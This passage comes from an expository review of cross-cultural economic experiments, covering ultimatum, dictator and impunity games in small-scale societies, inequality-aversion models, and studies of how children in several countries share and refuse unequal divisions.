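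Gurven suggests that the men most involved in the market may have been away when the games took place, which would hide an effect of trade. Differences between villages explained 13% of the variation in these offers, but chance alone would explain about 6% with 70 proposers in five villages. The village of La Pampita accounted for most of the remaining difference.

The recipients' guesses in the later study are better evidence that villages really differ, because they don't depend on the dictators' choices. The average guesses follow the average gifts only loosely. But Gurven and colleagues also compared the whole pattern of guesses in each village with the pattern of gifts in all nine. In six villages, the guesses matched the village's own gifts better than they matched the gifts in at least seven of the other eight villages. If residents had no specific knowledge of their own village, this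 should have happened in about two. Guesses were too low in every village except Jerusalem, by seven points on average.

Recipients' views on what a dictator ought to give also differed between villages. Village explained 21% of the variation in these answers, twice the share it explained for actual gifts. Recipients in Chacal thought giving 63% was appropriate, compared with 21% in Tacuaral, although only 13 people answered in Tacuaral.

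### Camps, resettled villages and neighbouring peoples

In the first project, proposers in the large Hadza camp offered 13 points more on average than those in the small camps. The averages imply that about 25 of the 55 proposers lived in the large camp. With a standard deviation of 16 points, groups of this size would rarely differ by more than nine points by chance, so the gap is probably real. Gurven and colleagues cite Frank Marlowe's work with the Hadza as a case where group size helps explain differences within a population. But there was only one large camp, so its higher offers could also reflect something else unusual about it, such as who was living there or how well they were getting on.

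A study of the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, covered more camps and looked at how stable their membership was. In *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter-gatherer cooperation*, Smith, Dyble and colleagues found large differences between camps, both in two experimental games and in what people actually gave each other. People shared more reciprocally in camps whose membership changed little. So the Agta may behave differently from one camp to another because they have different expectations of meeting the same partners again, even if they have all learned the same rules.

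Zimbabwe's land reform allowed another comparison between communities of similar people. In the early 1980s the government moved households individually onto land it had bought from commercial farmers, so most settlers' new neighbours were strangers. Abigail Barr ran the ultimatum game there in 1999, with 117 pairs in 14 resettled villages and six traditional ones nearby. Households in the traditional villages still had several times as many close relatives living in their village as resettled households did. If old family ties make people offer generously, the resettled villagers should have offered less.

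*More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe* (Kohler 2013) reports average offers of 45% in resettled villages and 41% in traditional ones, with refusal rates of 7% and 10%. With samples of 86 and 31, a four-point difference in offers would occur by chance about one time in seven. Kohler also fitted a model in which players dislike inequality and make random mistakes, with serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, and found that resettled villagers valued equality significantly more than traditional villagers did.

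The conclusion therefore depends on the model, and even a real difference could have several causes. Families who had to build a community with strangers may have learned to treat them fairly, or fair-minded people may have been more likely to join the program. Barr suggested that resettled villagers might simply be more cautious when they don't know how a neighbour will react.

The Achuar and Quichua of Ecuador provide the best evidence that something besides local conditions matters. They live side by side in similar forest and were paired with partners from the same pool, yet the Achuar offered 18 points more. With about 15 proposers in each group and a standard deviation of 16 points, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than 12 points. But this is a single comparison, and the groups could have differed in wealth or in their relations with the other players as well as in their customs.

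### How well a person's society predicts an offer

Differences between societies explained about 12% of the variation in individual ultimatum offers in the first project and 23% in the second. In the second project, they also explained 10% of the variation in dictator gifts and 28% in minimum acceptable offers.

Society's share of the variance compares the spread of societies' average gifts with the spread of individual gifts. If the averages have a standard deviation of six points and gifts within each society have a standard deviation of 18, the variances are the squares of these numbers, 36 and 324, and society accounts for 36 ÷ 360, or 10%, of the total. Two people picked at random from the same society would then differ by about 20 points on average, compared with about 21 for two people picked without regard to society, so knowing a dictator's society would hardly improve a guess about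 what that person will give.

A person's society predicts their refusals much better than their gifts, possibly because members of a society agree more about what to tolerate than about how generous to be. But the high thresholds of the Gusii and the Maragoli may account for much of the 28%.

Knowing which of nine neighbouring villages a Tsimane dictator lived in was about as informative as knowing which population a dictator in the second project belonged to (the 10% for dictator gifts), even though those populations ranged from Siberian hunters to workers in Accra. Barr and colleagues explain that the researchers in the second project also told players that their partner came from their own village, workplace or town. Gifts that seem to show how a society treats strangers may therefore show how people in a few villages treat their neighbours.

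A low share does not prove that norms are weak, because a single decision is a poor measure of a person. Someone who usually gives 40% might give 30% one day and 50% the next, and when each person plays only once, this fluctuation is counted as variation between individuals. Repeated games can measure how much a person's decisions vary, which seems to depend on the time between games. In Fiji, Henrich and Henrich's *Fairness Without Punishment* found that a person's dictator gift, together with sex and wealth, predicted 90% of the variation in ultimatum offers. Among the Tsimane, Gurven and colleagues found correlations of 0.42 to 0.61 between two dictator gifts on the same day in seven of nine villages, and no significant relationship in the other two. In another Tsimane village, gifts in two dictator games played two years apart were unrelated.

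The two-year comparison is more informative about lasting preferences, because people who play twice in one morning may just repeat themselves. However, it came from one village, and the participants were not all the same both times.

### Local norms, circumstances or moods

Lamba and Mace had criticized the cross-cultural projects on similar grounds before the ultimatum study in India appeared. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour*, replied that the Indian findings extended their work and did not contradict it. In their shorter letter, *Culture does account for variation in game behavior*, they rejected the charge that they had mostly sampled single communities. Eight of 15 sites in the first project and 11 of 16 in the second covered more than one community. They also argued that norms apply to particular contexts, so people who share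 a norm will behave differently when conditions differ.

It is reasonable to think that norms depend on circumstances. A rule such as "share more when food is short" would produce different behavior in a good year and a bad one. But allowing for such rules makes a theory of norms harder to test, since a difference between two villages could mean either two norms or one norm in two situations. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what people think the rule is, as well as what they do.

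The Tsimane study points at least partly to local norms, since residents of different villages gave different answers about the right gift in the same game. But these opinions did not account for the village differences in behavior, which were just as significant after the researchers adjusted for what each dictator considered appropriate.

Other results cast doubt on whether these are firm norms. In a second game, players knew that the researchers would announce every dictator's name and gift afterwards. If each village had a rule that people enforced, gifts should have clustered more tightly around it. The average gift rose from 41% to 45%, but gifts varied as much as before, and village now explained only 5% of the variation. Players who heard of a low gift were disappointed but rarely criticized the giver. How long someone had lived in a village also made no significant difference to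 their gift, although a newcomer should need time to learn a local rule.

Gurven and colleagues therefore suggest that the villages may differ in passing moods. Dictators gave about what they said they would give a friend (41%), and far more than they said they would give an enemy (19%). An anonymous partner in a small village is still one of a few dozen familiar people, so a recent quarrel or a good drinking party could change what everyone gives. If so, the same nine villages would rank differently a few years later. Nobody had tested this when they wrote, and the village with two rounds of games offers only weak evidence, partly because the researchers changed the procedure there. They put the coins in front of the dictator in that village, but on a line between the two players in the nine villages, which may have made giving easier.

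They also suggest why moods might matter more among the Tsimane than in industrial countries. Where people expect punishment for a low offer, everyone has a reason to stay close to the accepted share, and small local differences disappear. The Gusii of Kenya fit this idea well, since they would refuse most low offers and their offers varied very little. The Pahari Korwa fit it too, with almost no refusals and large differences between villages. The Hadza do not, because they often refused low offers but their camps still differed.

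## Separating fairness from fear of rejection

Researchers have used two methods to find out how much of an ultimatum offer comes from fear of refusal. One is to calculate which offer would have earned proposers the most and check whether they offered more than that. The other is to remove the responder's veto and see how far offers fall.

### The offer that earns the most

Suppose 20 responders in a village each state the lowest offer they would accept out of ten coins:

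| Offer | Responders who accept | Coins the proposer keeps | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 coin | 8 of 20 | 9 | 3.60 |
| 2 coins | 12 of 20 | 8 | 4.80 |
| 3 coins | 17 of 20 | 7 | 5.95 |
| 4 coins | 19 of 20 | 6 | 5.70 |
| 5 coins | 20 of 20 | 5 | 5.00 |

An offer of three coins maximizes a proposer's income. If proposers in this village know how their neighbours will respond and offer 4.2 coins on average, they give 1.2 coins more than self-interest requires.

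A single responder's answer can move this benchmark by 10% of the stake. If one more responder refused three coins, that offer would earn an average of only 5.60 coins, and four coins would become the best choice. A proposer who mistakenly offers four coins instead of three loses only a quarter of a coin on average, so an offer slightly above the benchmark is weak evidence of generosity.

### Where proposers offered more than they needed to

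Henrich and colleagues made this comparison for the first field project, using actual refusals. They could not estimate an income-maximizing offer for the Quichua, Tsimane, Aché or Kazakhs, who refused no offers, or for the Au and Gnau, whose refusals were not clearly related to offer size.

To see how much the other results depended on chance, they drew offers at random from the real ones, with repeats, and recalculated the average offer and the income-maximizing offer. They did this 1,000 times for each group. The Shona in this table are the Zimbabwean villagers, and the Sangu are farmers and herders in Tanzania:

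| Group | Average offer | Highest income-maximizing offer in any redraw | Redraws in which the average offer was below the income-maximizing offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achuar | 43% | 30% | 0% |
| Shona | 44% | 40% | 0% |
| Orma | 44% | 40% | 0% |
| Sangu herders | 42% | 33% | 0% |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 25% | 1% |
| Mapuche | 34% | 33% | 2% |
| Hadza | 33% | not reported | 26% |
| Sangu farmers | 41% | not reported | 59% |

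Proposers in the first six groups seem to have offered more than the income-maximizing amount, while the Hadza and the Sangu farmers offered roughly that amount. Henrich and colleagues conclude that even the students in Pittsburgh offered too much to be maximizing income, but their figure in the last column, 14%, is too high to rule out chance by the usual standards.

The zeros in the table are also less certain than they look. Orma responders received no offers of 20% or less, and Sangu herders received one. Resampling the data cannot show how people would have responded to offers they never received.

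The strategy method in the second project avoids this problem. Only one of 33 Tsimane responders would have refused an offer of 10%, so a proposer who offered that little could expect to earn about 87% of the stake. Tsimane proposers instead offered 27% on average, which left them 73%. Unless they badly misjudged their neighbours, fear of refusal does not explain why they offered so much.

### Risk and pessimism

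Someone who dislikes risk might offer more than the income-maximizing amount for purely selfish reasons. Economists often model risk aversion by assuming that a sum of money x is worth x to the power ρ, where a ρ below one means each extra coin is worth less than the last. If ρ is 0.5 in the invented village, each sum is worth its square root. Offering three coins is then worth 0.85 × √7, or 2.25, while offering four is worth 0.95 × √6, or 2.33, so the cautious proposer offers four. A typical laboratory estimate of ρ is 0.81, and at that value three coins is still the best offer.

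Henrich and colleagues calculated how much risk aversion would explain the actual offers, and judged the amount implausible for five groups. The Shona required the least of the five, but a Shona proposer would still have had to value a 50% chance of winning $9 no more than a guaranteed four cents, which implies a ρ of about 0.13. At the laboratory value of ρ, the same gamble is worth about $3.80. The researchers also offered real gambles to the Mapuche and the Sangu. Both groups tended to favour risk, and people's choices did not predict their offers. Risk aversion is therefore a poor explanation for the excess.

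Pessimism is harder to rule out, because proposers do not know how often people refuse each offer. Henrich and colleagues use the highest benchmark from the 1,000 redraws to represent a very pessimistic proposer. Machiguenga and Mapuche offers were about one point above it, and Shona and Orma offers about four. These proposers behaved as if they were offering slightly more than the highest amount they thought anyone might refuse. Pessimism explains the offers of the Achuar and the Sangu herders less well, since they were 13 and 9 points above that benchmark.

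Proposers who are pessimistic enough about acceptance can justify almost any offer up to half, so testing this explanation requires evidence about what they expected. The little evidence available is mixed. Dutch proposers' guesses about acceptance were far from the true rates, which makes misjudgment plausible elsewhere. But the few Machiguenga who offered half told Henrich they were sure their neighbours would accept less. Henrich and colleagues also suggest that some proposers dread a refusal as an awkward insult. Such proposers offer more than would maximize their income, to avoid the insult rather than out of generosity.

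### Taking away the veto

Cooper and Kagel (2013), in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, put the income-maximizing offer at about 40 to 45% in typical laboratory experiments, which is also what students usually offer. Comparing the two therefore does little to show whether students are motivated by fairness or by fear of rejection, since both motives would lead to much the same offer.

Forsythe and colleagues separated fairness from fear of rejection by running the ultimatum and dictator games under matching conditions, for $5 and then for $10. When the money was real, offers fell sharply if the recipient could not refuse them. Cooper and Kagel report that the most common offer dropped from half to nothing. Bolton and colleagues describe the $10 dictator game differently, with $3 as the most common gift, 79% of dictators giving something and 20% giving half. The two accounts may refer to different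 stakes. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List 2007) reports an average gift of roughly 20%. Students evidently offered more when their partner could refuse, but most still gave something in the dictator game.

In the impunity game, the recipient can refuse, as Güth and Kocher recommend, but a refusal costs the proposer nothing. Bolton and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bolton and Zwick compared this game with an ultimatum game. Proposers had $4 and chose between an equal split and one that favoured them, such as $3.40 for themselves and $0.60 for the other player. In the last five of ten rounds, proposers chose the unequal split and responders accepted it in 30% of the ultimatum games and in every impunity game. Hiding the choices from the experimenter raised the ultimatum game figure only to 46%. Each version had ten proposers, but the difference between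 the two games is so large that fear of losing money through a refusal must have influenced most of them.

Impunity players gave much less than ordinary dictators do. Bolton and colleagues traced this to the number of rounds. Their dictators seemed to decide on a total to give over the whole session rather than an amount for each game. So when the same people play two games in a row, as in the second field project, their first gift may affect their second.

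### The gap between the games by society

The simplest measure of fear is a group's average ultimatum offer minus its average dictator gift. Barr and colleagues report both for all 15 populations in the second project. These are eight of them, with the average minimum acceptable offer for comparison:

| Population | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Gap in points | Minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
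| Sursurunga | 41% | 51% | +10 | 37% |
| US students | 32% | 41% | +9 | 21% |
| Gusii | 33% | 40% | +7 | 38% |
| Tsimane | 26% | 27% | +1 | 7% |
| Rural Missouri | 47% | 48% | +1 | 28% |
| Hadza | 26% | 26% | 0 | 25% |
| Samburu | 40% | 35% | −5 | 6% |
| Maragoli | 35% | 25% | −10 | 30% |

The Gusii are the clearest case of people offering more because they feared rejection. Their most common dictator gift was 30%, and their most common ultimatum offer was 40%. Most Gusii responders would have refused 30% and accepted 40%, so proposers added about as much as they needed to. The average ultimatum offer was seven points higher than the average dictator gift, and the amounts varied so little from person to person that chance could not plausibly explain the gap. The gap among the 19 US students is larger but much less certain, because the amounts they gave varied far more.

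The Tsimane had almost no reason to fear rejection, and they added almost nothing to their offers. This agrees with the first method, which also gave no sign that fear of rejection drove their offers.

Subtracting dictator gifts from ultimatum offers gives odd results elsewhere. Hadza responders were quite willing to refuse, yet Hadza proposers offered no more than they gave as dictators, whereas in the first project they had offered an average of 13 points more. Either the Hadza stopped fearing refusal within a few years or the gap is too unstable to measure fear in samples of this size. In rural Missouri, different people played the two games and only 15 played as dictators, so a real gap of several points could have gone undetected.

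The Maragoli gap is negative, so it cannot be a measure of fear. Maragoli proposers made their offers after long sessions that had left some players angry. If every proposer's offer is matched with every responder's answers, 51% of the Maragoli pairings end in refusal, compared with 14% across all the populations. The Maragoli who cut their offers between the games were relatively poor and had given a lot as dictators. They may have been trying to win back money they regretted giving away. If so, they misjudged what their neighbours would accept, because most of these proposers earned nothing from the ultimatum game.

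If fear of rejection produces the gap, the gap should be wider where responders demand more. The correlation between the gap and the average minimum acceptable offer is only about 0.2 across all 15 populations, but it rises to about 0.55 without the Maragoli. There may be a relationship that this one unusual population hides.

Proposers may fear rejection even if they offer the same amount in the ultimatum and dictator games. Someone who would give four coins out of kindness, and who believes that responders refuse anything under three, offers four in both games. The fear doesn't change the offer, because the proposer already expects four coins to be accepted. Subtracting the dictator offer from the ultimatum offer measures the strength of fear only if the two motives add together, but a proposer may instead offer the larger of the amounts that kindness and fear would each prompt.

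### A model with one number

Barr and colleagues built a model in which this happens. It assumes that people like money and dislike inequality, and that populations differ only in how much they dislike it. For two players, the value of an outcome to either of them is

u = x − (α/4)(difference)²

where x is the player's own share of the stake, the difference is the gap between the two shares, and α measures the dislike of inequality. Someone with an α of zero cares only about money. The square makes large gaps disproportionately unpleasant. In a simpler model with a constant penalty for each coin of difference, a dictator gives either half or nothing, which does not fit the many gifts in between.

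A dictator who gives x keeps 1 − x, so the difference is 1 − 2x and the outcome is worth

u = (1 − x) − (α/4)(1 − 2x)²

Giving slightly more costs the dictator one unit of money for each unit given and reduces the displeasure at inequality by α(1 − 2x). The best gift is where the two are equal, so that α(1 − 2x) = 1, which gives

x = 1/2 − 1/(2α)

If α is below 1, giving away even the first coin reduces inequality too little to make up for the lost money, so the dictator gives nothing. No dictator in this model gives more than half, because that would cost money and create inequality in the recipient's favor.

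A responder who refuses gets no money and faces no inequality, so a refusal is worth zero. Accepting an offer of x is worthwhile if

x ≥ (α/4)(1 − 2x)²

Writing d for the difference 1 − 2x turns this into αd² + 2d − 2 ≤ 0. The ordinary formula for quadratic equations then gives two limits for x:

lowest acceptable offer = 1/2 + (1 − √(1 + 2α))/(2α)

highest acceptable offer = 1/2 + (1 + √(1 + 2α))/(2α), or the whole stake if that is smaller

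A dictator with an α of 4 gives 1/2 − 1/8, or 0.375 of the stake. The square root of 1 + 8 is 3, so the lowest offer the same person would accept is 1/2 − 2/8, or 0.25. At that offer the difference between the players is 0.5, and the displeasure it causes is 0.5², or 0.25, which exactly offsets the 0.25 received. The highest acceptable offer is 1/2 + 4/8, or the whole stake. Anyone with an α above 4 would refuse an offer of the whole stake.

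A proposer with an α of 4 who expects the responder to have the same α offers 0.375 of the stake in both games, because the offer they prefer is already acceptable. The model predicts no gap between the games whenever α is at least 1.5, which corresponds to a dictator gift of at least one-sixth of the stake. Proposers who would give less than that raise their ultimatum offer to the lowest acceptable amount. The gap is largest when α is exactly 1, because the proposer then gives nothing as a dictator but has to offer 1 − √3/2, or 0.134, in the ultimatum game.

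### Testing the model against the averages

As the model predicts, average ultimatum offers rose almost one for one with average dictator gifts across the 15 populations. This suggests that differences in fear of rejection explain only a small part of why some populations offer more than others. The Gusii are an exception because they gave 30% as dictators but offered more in the ultimatum game, where the model predicts no increase. The Sursurunga are another, since their average offer was just above the model's maximum of half.

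The model also fits the third-party punishment game, in which an onlooker can have the dictator fined. Offers were about five points lower than in the ordinary dictator game, or six after Barr and colleagues adjusted for population and session size, even though fear of a fine should have raised them. The model averages inequality over three people, including the onlooker, who starts with half the stake, so the gap between dictator and recipient counts for less. For people with a fairly strong dislike of inequality, the best gift becomes 1/2 − 3/(4α). For an α of 4, that is 31% instead of 37.5%, a fall of six points. The comparison is imperfect because the third-party game took place in separate sessions, mostly with different people in the active roles.

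Responders fit much less well. A population's average dictator gift implies a value of α, which in turn implies a lowest acceptable offer. Treating a whole population as one average person is crude, but the misses are large:

| Population | Dictator gift | Implied α | Predicted lowest acceptable offer | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US students | 32% | 2.8 | 22% | 21% |
| Gusii | 33% | 2.9 | 22% | 38% |
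| Yasawa | 35% | 3.3 | 23% | 6% |
| Accra | 42% | 6.3 | 29% | 13% |
| Sanquianga | 47% | 16.7 | 35% | 12% |

Barr and colleagues report that their statistical test rejected the predicted relationship for only three populations. Lowest acceptable offers were too high among the Gusii and too low among the Tsimane and in the Tanzanian village of Isanga. This test looks far too lenient. On Yasawa, the average from 34 responders has a standard error of about two points and the prediction is about as uncertain, so a 17-point gap between them is well beyond chance. The test would be this lenient if it used the spread of individual answers instead of the standard error of the average, and the researchers' table of results mislabels the first as the second.

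Responders in most of these populations therefore refused less than their gifts as dictators would predict. Barr and colleagues considered whether responders dislike wasting money, since a refusal destroys the whole stake. That might explain the results in Yasawa and Accra, but the Gusii refused more than predicted and are unlikely to enjoy waste. The researchers suggest instead that most populations disapprove of vengeance while the Gusii approve of it, though they had independent evidence of such an attitude only for Yasawa. If they are right, the model needs a second number for how people feel about punishing, and the value of α that best explains a population's gifts will not predict its refusals.

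The model also predicts that players will never refuse or fine an offer, because it assumes everyone knows what everyone else will accept. In the real data, matching every offer with every possible partner's answers produces refusals in 14% of cases and fines in 30%. Barr and colleagues think a version in which players are unsure of each other's preferences would do better.

### The people who gave almost nothing

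Everyone outside Missouri who made an ultimatum offer had usually just played as a dictator, so Barr and colleagues could compare each person's two decisions:

| Dictator gift | Average gift | Average ultimatum offer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing or 10% | 5.8% | 28.7% | +22.9 |
| 20% or more | 42.0% | 40.7% | −1.3 |
| Everyone | 36.5% | 38.9% | +2.4 |

The small average rise came entirely from the roughly 15% of people who had given nothing or 10%. The slight fall among the others could easily be due to chance. Barr and colleagues take this as support for their model, in which only the least generous dictators need to raise their offers.

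The model correctly predicts that offers rise from the dictator game to the ultimatum game, but it underestimates the size of the rise. It allows a rise of at most 13 points when people can choose any amount. In the experiment they could offer only multiples of 10%, which raises the limit to 20 points. Someone with an α of 1, for example, would give nothing as a dictator but would have to offer 20% in the ultimatum game, because an offer of 10% would be rejected. The average rise was 23 points, which is above this limit, even though the model predicts a rise of only 10 points for many people in the group.

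One likely reason is that the model gives proposers and responders in a population the same α. But a selfish proposer usually faces responders who dislike inequality more than the proposer does, and so demand more than a selfish responder would.

The other problem is regression to the mean. A person's gift varies from one occasion to the next, so a group chosen for having given very little the first time will usually give more the second time, even if the game is the same. Suppose two dictator gifts by the same person had a correlation of 0.5, about the same as in most of the nine Tsimane villages, and gifts were equally spread on both occasions. The low givers started almost 31 points below the overall average of 36.5%. In a second dictator game, they would be expected to make up half that distance and give about 21%, a rise of 15 points, even though no responder could reject their gift.

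On these assumptions, about two-thirds of the 23 points would have appeared even without fear of rejection. Fear probably explains some of the rest, but we can't tell how much because the experiment had no group that played the dictator game twice. The small rise of 2.4 points among all the players is a better estimate of the average change between the games, because those players weren't selected by their first gift.

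### What else the subtraction measures

The dictator game always came first, which could bias the gap between dictator and ultimatum offers in either direction. Players who had just given 40% might repeat it out of habit or to be consistent, which would hide any fear of rejection. Players who thought about the session as a whole, like those Bolton and colleagues studied, might feel they had already been generous and offer less in the ultimatum game. The Maragoli who gave a lot and then cut their offers fit the second pattern, though regression to the mean would produce it too.

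Giving each game to different people avoids these order effects, as comparisons across student experiments generally do. The pooled averages in *Social preferences across different populations* imply a gap of 16 points, much larger than the 2.4 points in the second project or the nine points among its students. The pooled experiments also differ from the second project in who played and how, so order may explain only part of the difference. Alternating the order within each population would have shown how much order affected the gap.

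Subtracting dictator offers from ultimatum offers can, at best, separate fear of rejection from all other motives for giving. The remainder is not all fairness, because dictators may also be following a norm or trying to look good. Camerer and Thaler (1995), in *Anomalies*, concluded that ultimatum results hold up well when the stakes or the players' nationality change, but that dictator results are sensitive to many details of the design. The estimated difference between the two games is therefore sensitive to those details too.

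List's experiment at the University of Maryland shows how much dictators' giving can depend on the options available to them. Every student received $5, and dictators received another $5 that they could share with their partner. In the standard version, 71% of dictators gave something, and the average gift was $1.33. List let other dictators either give money or take $1 from their partner. Only 35% gave anything, and the average gift fell to 33 cents. When dictators could take up to $5, 10% gave and the average dictator took $2.48.

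A dictator who simply prefers more equal payoffs should not give less when the option to take is added. List suggests that people infer from the available choices what kind of behavior the situation calls for.

Suppose the same students would offer $2 out of $5 in an ultimatum game. If we subtracted the gift from the standard dictator game, we would attribute 67 cents of that offer to fear of rejection. If we instead subtracted the gift from the version where dictators could take $1, we would attribute $1.67 to fear, even though the responders and their power to reject are the same in both calculations.

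## Children's choices in different societies

If adults in different societies divide money differently because they have learned different norms, young children should differ less across societies than adults do, and the differences should grow with age. If the cause is instead poverty or suspicion of a visiting experimenter, the differences are more likely to appear at all ages. To see when the differences appear, researchers have offered children in many countries simple choices about sweets and other small rewards.

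### Free and costly sharing in six societies

House, Silk and colleagues (2013), in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, tested 326 children aged 3 to 14 in Los Angeles, on Yasawa Island in Fiji, and among the Aka of the Central African Republic, the Himba of Namibia, the Shuar of Ecuador and the Martu of Australia. They also tested 120 adults, drawn from every group except the Martu. In the children's task, a child sat opposite another child they knew and chose one of two trays of food placed between them. Each child then got the food on their own side of the chosen tray.

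In the costly choice, one tray held two pieces of food for the chooser and none for the partner, while the other held one piece for each. In the free choice, the chooser got one piece either way and decided only whether the partner got one too. Each child also made both choices with nobody sitting opposite. This showed how often people picked the equal tray for reasons that had nothing to do with sharing:

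| Who chose | Equal tray, free choice, nobody opposite | Equal tray, free choice, partner opposite | Equal tray, costly choice, nobody opposite | Equal tray, costly choice, partner opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 51% | 60% | 22% | 34% |
| Adults | 43% | 73% | 33% | 57% |

The 34% in the last column overstates children's generosity, because 22% gave up a piece of food even when nobody was there to receive one. The partner's presence accounts for only about 12 percentage points.

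In all six societies, sharing that required children to give something up fell from age three until about seven to nine. It then rose much more in some societies than in others, moving towards the level of the local adults in each. Sharing that required no sacrifice rose steadily with age and differed little between societies.

House and colleagues reached this conclusion by comparing four statistical models. Each model's weight can be read roughly as its probability of being the best of the four. For costly sharing, a model with a separate age curve for each society had a weight of 1.00. For free sharing, a model with the same curves for every society had a weight of 0.94. Some samples were very small, with 22 Martu, 35 Aka and 37 Shuar children. The method pulls each society's estimates towards the overall average, so it is more likely to miss real differences than to produce false ones,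 but the size of the gap between any two societies at a given age is uncertain.

The researchers take the contrast between the two choices as support for the theory that norms matter most where cooperation requires a sacrifice. The reason may be more mundane. Few people anywhere have a motive to withhold food they can't keep, so a norm has little behavior to change.

Other evidence suggests that societies already differ before middle childhood. Rochat and colleagues asked three- and five-year-olds in seven cultures to divide six or seven food items between themselves and the experimenter. According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, keeping everything was the most common response in four of the seven. Selfishness declined with age in several cultures but not all. The partner was an adult, so the results may reflect how children share with adults rather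 than with each other.

### Telling children what is right

Children may become more like the adults around them because they learn a norm, or just because they come to live under the same conditions. In *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) tested the role of norms directly by stating a norm to participants. The participants were 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults from eight societies: Berlin, Phoenix, Pune in India, La Plata in Argentina, the Wichí of Argentina, the Shuar, the Hadza and the island of Tanna in Vanuatu.

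Researchers randomly assigned 720 children in six of the societies to watch one of three videos before choosing. In each video, a local adult talked about the two options. In the generous version, the adult said that one reward each was right and that keeping both was wrong. In the selfish version, the adult said the opposite, and in the neutral version, that both choices were fine. The child then made the costly choice from the earlier study, but this time the partner was absent and anonymous.

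Compared with the neutral video, the generous video multiplied the odds of sharing by about 4.3, and the selfish one cut them by almost two-thirds. If 30% of a group would share after the neutral video, these estimates imply that about 65% would share after the generous one and 13% after the selfish one.

House and colleagues conclude that this responsiveness develops similarly across societies. A model in which it did so had a weight of 0.53, compared with 0.01 for one in which each society developed differently. But the 720 children were divided between six societies and three videos, so each group had only about 40 children, whose ages ranged over many years. The study could easily have missed moderate differences between societies. The separate results for each society may show one such difference, since children in Berlin and Phoenix responded to the videos by the age of four, while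 those in the other four societies did so reliably only from about six to eight.

It is also unclear how much responsiveness grows with age. A model with no growth had a weight of 0.45, almost as high as the best model's. This is a problem for the larger argument that children start to behave like local adults because they become more willing to follow norms at the same age.

There is better evidence that children come to behave like local adults. Among children who saw the neutral video, choices began to follow those of adults in the same society after about age eight, and the relationship was statistically reliable after about age ten. At the youngest ages, the relationship was reversed. Young children in Berlin and La Plata were the least likely to share, although adults there were the most likely.

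Older children in Pune and Tanna shared less than adults there. When the researchers asked adults whether the generous or the selfish video was more correct, both places were almost evenly divided, so there may have been no clear norm for children to learn. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, but the Phoenix results give it some support. Adults in Phoenix also shared only about half the time, but far more of them judged the generous video correct, and their children did move towards adult behavior.

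Adults' views about the videos also predicted their own choices. Those who judged the generous video more correct had about five times the odds of sharing. They gave this judgment after making their own choice, so some may have been justifying it. People were also more likely to share if others in their society favoured the generous video, whatever they thought themselves. Self-justification is less of a problem for this second result, but the estimate only narrowly excludes zero and rests on seven societies.

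The children may simply have been obeying. An adult on a screen had told them what was wrong, and the experimenter then checked that they remembered by pointing to each option and asking whether it was right or wrong. House and colleagues suggest that the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix may have heard the statement as what adults wanted them to do. Obedience can pass a norm from adults to children, but it doesn't show that children would follow the norm when nobody had just stated it. In a 2025 experiment, *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, participants instead had to infer the norm from a brief exposure to a new setting. By middle childhood they could do this, and they applied the norm only in that setting.

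Statements about punishment had less consistent effects. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) studied 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies. Children's willingness to punish developed similarly in all six, but it changed in response to a stated norm in only some of them.

### Refusing less and refusing more

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, studied whether children would refuse treats rather than whether they would give them away. They tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. An experimenter placed sweets or other small treats on two trays, one for each child. One child could pull a green handle to deliver the treats to both children, or a red handle to drop them all into a bowl, so that neither got any.

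Each child in the deciding role accepted or refused 16 divisions, half of which were equal. The unequal divisions gave 429 of these children one treat and their partner four, and gave the other 437 four treats and their partner one. The researchers measured dislike of inequality by how much more often a child refused unequal divisions than equal ones.

Children in all seven countries came to refuse to accept less than their partner. They began doing so earliest in the United States and Canada, between the ages of four and six, and latest in Mexico, by about ten. Only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda came to refuse to accept more than their partner, and they did so several years after they began refusing less.

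The first kind of refusal resembles an ultimatum responder turning down 20% of the stake, and the second resembles turning down 80%. But the experimenter set the division, so a refusal couldn't punish the partner for being greedy. By giving up one treat, a child who refused the smaller share could still deny the partner four and keep the partner from getting ahead. This was the only behavior that appeared in every society. Blake and colleagues say a fairness norm or a concern for status could explain it, but they also cite earlier work suggesting that young Western children do it out of spite. It may therefore have little to do with a shared rule of fairness.

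Refusing to get more than someone else is easier to interpret as fairness than refusing to get less, because it leaves the child worse off without any gain in rank. The child also gives up four treats instead of one, which may affect the age at which this behavior appears. In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) found that Finnish children, even five-year-olds, would throw an item away rather than have more than someone else.

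The Ugandan children's refusal of an advantage is hard to explain. Blake and colleagues mention that the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, who may have encouraged equal sharing. They also suggest that children learn to refuse an advantage where adults often trade with strangers. However, the Ugandan children came from small villages where people lived by farming and labour, and so did the children in India, Mexico and Peru, who did not refuse an advantage.

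The study included no adults, so it could not show whether children were moving towards local norms. Boston College's *The emergence of cooperation* describes a later project in which the same group of researchers tested more than 400 children aged 5 to 13 in Canada, Peru, Uganda, the United States and among the Shuar, and asked almost 90 adults in the same communities what was right. Younger children tended to be self-interested, and with age their decisions about unequal divisions moved towards what local adults considered fair. The researchers asked fewer than 20 adults per community on average, so the estimates of each local norm are rough.

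### How far the tasks match the adult games

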